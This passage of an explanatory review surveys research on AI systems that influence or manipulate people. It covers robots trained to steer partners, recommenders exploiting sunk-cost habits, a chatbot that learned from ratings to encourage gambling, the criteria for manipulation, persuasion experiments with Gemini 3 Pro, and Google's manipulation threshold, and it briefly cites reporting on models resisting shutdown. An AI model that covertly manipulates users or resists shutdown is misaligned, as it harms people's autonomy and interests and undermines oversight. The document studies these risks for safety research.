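Removing the reward for one kind of change may also leave a related reward in place. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose a developer leaves Alice's opinions about salt out of the calculation but still rewards the assistant for keeping her relaxed. If the easiest way to relax her is to persuade her that salt is harmless, the assistant will learn to do that anyway.

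Researchers also disagree about when an incentive is gone. *Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examines a recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks. On one plausible interpretation, the system still influences people in a goal-directed way, because it would adapt its behaviour if people responded differently to its recommendations. This could happen, for example, if its developers built the prediction model from the clicks of people whom earlier recommendations had changed. The system would gain no reward by changing its current users, but its predictions of what they like would reflect past influence.

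Penalties on preference shift, like the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested, apply to the shift itself, so they could reduce even drift that the system has no incentive to cause. But they also give the system an incentive to prevent changes that people would welcome.

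## When is influence wanted, and what makes it manipulation?

Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to change people, and a robot that shares a kitchen with someone may need to change what that person does next. Removing every incentive to influence people would defeat the purpose of these systems. Some researchers have instead trained systems to influence others in tasks where everyone agrees on what counts as success.

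### Training a system to influence its partner

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied robots that meet the same opponent or partner repeatedly. Their method, called LILI, has three parts:

1. After each round, a neural network compresses the record of that round into eight numbers, which represent the strategy the other player will probably use next.
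2. A second network learns to predict the next round's events and rewards from those numbers, so that they carry useful information.
3. The policy takes the numbers as input, and RL trains it to maximise total reward over many rounds.

The learner gets no reward for influence as such. It learns to influence the other player because its horizon extends beyond the current round.

In an air hockey test, one robot arm learned to block shots from another, the striker, which always aimed away from where the learner had last blocked. Moving at random blocked 18 per cent of shots, a standard RL algorithm 44 per cent and LILI 91 per cent. The learner also earned a bonus for blocking on the left. A version of LILI that counted only the current round's reward faced shots spread evenly across the table. The full version got the striker to shoot left 41 per cent of the time, out of a possible 50 per cent,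 since the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. The full version's average reward was 1.15 per round, compared with 1.0 without influence.

The evidence from human play is much more limited. One expert took 40 shots against each of two learners. The standard algorithm blocked 18, and LILI without influence blocked 29. The influencing version was too brittle for human opponents because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and missed when people shot imperfectly. Xie and colleagues showed that RL can learn to steer a robot that follows a fixed rule, but they did not show that it can steer a person.

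Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested influence on people. Offline RL learns from existing recordings, so the system does not have to practise on anyone. The researchers used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, and recorded pairs of people playing 20 games under the normal rules. In five more games, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player didn't know this.

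They then changed the scoring in one kitchen so that a soup counted double if the system's human partner delivered it. None of the recordings showed a player passing a plate to get the other to serve, but some players had put plates on counters and some had picked up nearby plates. By combining these behaviors, the system learned to leave a plate beside its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup.

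In a second experiment, tomato soup counted double, and the system also estimated its partner's current strategy. It learned to block the way to the onions while the partner was heading for them, and to go back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

Ten people tested the systems, with 30 games for each combination of kitchen and method. In the first experiment, offline RL scored higher than systems that imitated the recordings and one trained in simulation with other artificial players. In the second, the version that estimated the partner's strategy did best. All the methods in the second experiment scored about the same with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, so Hong and colleagues attribute the gain to changes in people's behaviour. The comparison does not fully establish this, because a system that was better only at adapting to people's changes of plan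 would also lose its advantage with a partner that never changed. Scores also rose between the first and last 100 steps of a game, but some rise is likely anyway because no soup is ready at the start.

### Changing how people express preferences

Developers can also influence the people who give feedback, in order to make the feedback easier to interpret. RLHF has to assume how people turn what they want into choices between clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the assumption. The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward collected within each clip, known as its partial return. An alternative is that they compare regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

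regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)], summed over the steps of the clip.

V\* is the total reward still obtainable from a state with the best play, and Q\* is the total obtainable after taking action aₜ in that state.

In their delivery game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One clip shows the vehicle driving three moves away from the goal and collecting three coins, and another shows it driving three moves towards the goal and collecting none. The coin clip has the higher partial return, 0 against −3. But the vehicle can then finish with at most 37 points, compared with 40 after the direct route, so the coin clip has a regret of 3 and the direct clip a regret of 0. Someone who judges by regret will choose the direct clip, and a learner that assumes people judge by partial return will treat that choice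 as evidence that coins are bad.

Participants learned the points system, so they knew the true reward function. The researchers then tried three interventions: displaying the partial return or regret of each clip, training people to calculate one of these figures, and rewording the question. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", they asked some participants which path had better immediate outcomes, and others which reflected better decision-making.

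| Intervention | Intended basis for choices | People with / without it | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
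| Train people, then test them in a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then test them in a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

In a version of the game that involved chance, rewording the question did not significantly move choices towards the intended basis. Displaying the figures is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that RLHF is supposed to discover. The results of the smaller experiments are also less certain than their significance tests suggest, because the tests count each judgement as a separate observation, so ten people who each make 50 choices count as 500 observations.

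In Critch and Krueger's notation, these interventions are meant to change B, the mapping from preferences to behaviour, but not the preferences p. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues bring B closer to what the algorithm assumes, which should make its inferences about preferences more accurate. However, they assigned participants their preferences through a points system, so the experiments cannot show whether people with preferences of their own would keep them after similar training.

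An outsider can check whether the influence helped by counting blocked shots or delivered soups, or by applying a known points system. A conversation about someone's marriage has no agreed score, so we need other criteria to judge an attempt to influence it.

### Four criteria for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and identifies four recurring elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend.

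Two of their examples show how the criteria work. In the first, an RL tutor chooses the order of maths exercises to improve learning. It might start with easy ones so that a pupil comes to believe she is good at maths. In the second, a recommender steers a viewer into a long video series, and the viewer keeps watching because of the time already spent on it, an example of the sunk cost fallacy.

| Criterion | Tutor | Video recommender |
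|---|---|---|
| Incentive: does influencing the person raise reward in training? | Yes | Yes |
| Intent: does the system act as though planning how its influence will serve an objective? | Yes, if it adapts the order to what each pupil believes | Yes, if it picks series for viewers who tend to finish them |
| Covertness: is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Partly | Mostly |
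| Harm: would the person have been better off without the influence? | Probably not | Probably |

Incentive and intent do not distinguish manipulation from wanted influence. Some researchers classify all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a tutor would be useless if it did not act on its incentive to change pupils' beliefs. They also think people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

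Covertness is a less clear test. The pupil has agreed to learn maths, but she doesn't know that the first exercises are there to build her confidence. If the tutor told her, the method would probably still work. Suppose the video service announces that it recommends this series because people who start it find it hard to stop. Some viewers will resent this and keep watching anyway. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that someone who knows about the influence and does not assent to it is being coerced, not manipulated. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and these viewers can close the app. A rule that prohibits only covert influence and coercion in this narrower sense would allow the announcement and the harm that follows. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes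 fails.

Harm distinguishes the cases best, but whether influence is harmful depends on what would have happened without it. The viewer might have watched something worse on another platform. The tutor might raise test scores while making the pupil dislike the subject, and the agreed measure of success would not show the damage. Influence that does good can also be objectionable. Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases the number of donors, partly because changing a default takes effort, and critics can say that this bypasses people's judgement.

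One way to rely less on outsiders' values is to ask the people affected. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. The pupil would probably endorse the tutor's influence both before and after, while the viewer might have set a limit that the recommender then led them to exceed. When the two answers conflict, the earlier one deserves more weight, because the system may have produced the later approval, as it did with Bob. But a company may not want to honour an answer that costs it money, and some people may want things for themselves that no company should help them get.

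### Can intent be tested?

One objection to using intent as a criterion is that nobody can determine intent from the parameters of a trained network. Carroll, Chan and colleagues largely concede this. Two of the definitions they discuss require knowing what a system expects its actions to cause and what it values, but language models and many RL systems have no separate component that stores either. Tools for interpreting networks may eventually help, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

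Behaviour still provides some evidence. *Discovering Agents* proposed asking whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A developer could apply this to the video recommender by training one copy on simulated viewers who feel bound to finish a series and another on simulated viewers who stop whenever they are bored. If only the first copy learns to push long series, the behaviour depends on its effect on viewers. Hong and colleagues' cooking system provides simpler evidence, since it stopped blocking its partner once the partner no longer went for the onions.

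Neither observation shows that a network plans internally, since training may have selected reactions that happened to work. Whether the network plans matters less to a developer who wants to prevent manipulation than it would in a criminal trial, because either way training favoured the behaviour for its effect on people.

Dropping intent from the definition of manipulation would create another problem, because accidents could then count. A system that tries actions at random might mislead someone once, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that this should count as manipulation. The law also varies, since manipulating financial markets requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The researchers also stress that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

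### How evaluators measure manipulation

Several recent tests check what a model writes without human participants. DarkBench, published in 2025, looks for patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for retaining users. OpenDeception uses conversations between simulated agents. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can count attempts at manipulation but cannot show whether they would succeed, because success depends on a person changing their mind.

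These researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two fictitious investment funds or chose between two fictitious food supplements. A third of the participants then read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of this second group. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

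In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when the instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave only the goal. The difference in results was much smaller:

| Topic | Effect of the model compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed opinions more and got more people to agree to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the versions |
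| Finance | Both versions changed more allocations and got more people to invest a bonus; explicit instructions had an advantage only in strengthening existing views |
| Health | Explicit instructions reversed more preferences; the version given only a goal strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did |

More manipulative tactics therefore did not reliably produce more influence. Appeals to fear or guilt even correlated with less change in people's views, although the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply to another.

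The experiment measures the influence of a whole conversation, including any honest arguments in it, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The experiment also covers only part of what Carroll, Chan and colleagues mean by manipulation. Causing serious harm would have been unethical, so the researchers used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm. They also supplied the hidden goal themselves and did not test whether training gives a model an incentive to manipulate.

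*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. It measures changes in belief to evaluate an interface that discloses such attempts. The hidden objective is essential to this definition because a good tutor also changes what people believe.

### A threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the new level concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change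 beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory and says it bases its testing on evaluations like those of Akbulut and colleagues.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets alert thresholds, designed to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. This usually means more safeguards, but Google may move the alert threshold instead if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This flexibility is understandable while the measurements are new, though it leaves much to the company's judgement.

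Google classifies harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone uses a model to cause harm. That category fits a propagandist using a model better than it fits the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation, which learned from user ratings to encourage gambling without being asked. Evaluators assessing misuse need to know how well a model can manipulate people when instructed to. To catch manipulation learned from feedback, they would also have to measure how often it manipulates people when its instructions contain no hidden goal, and whether further training on feedback makes this more common.
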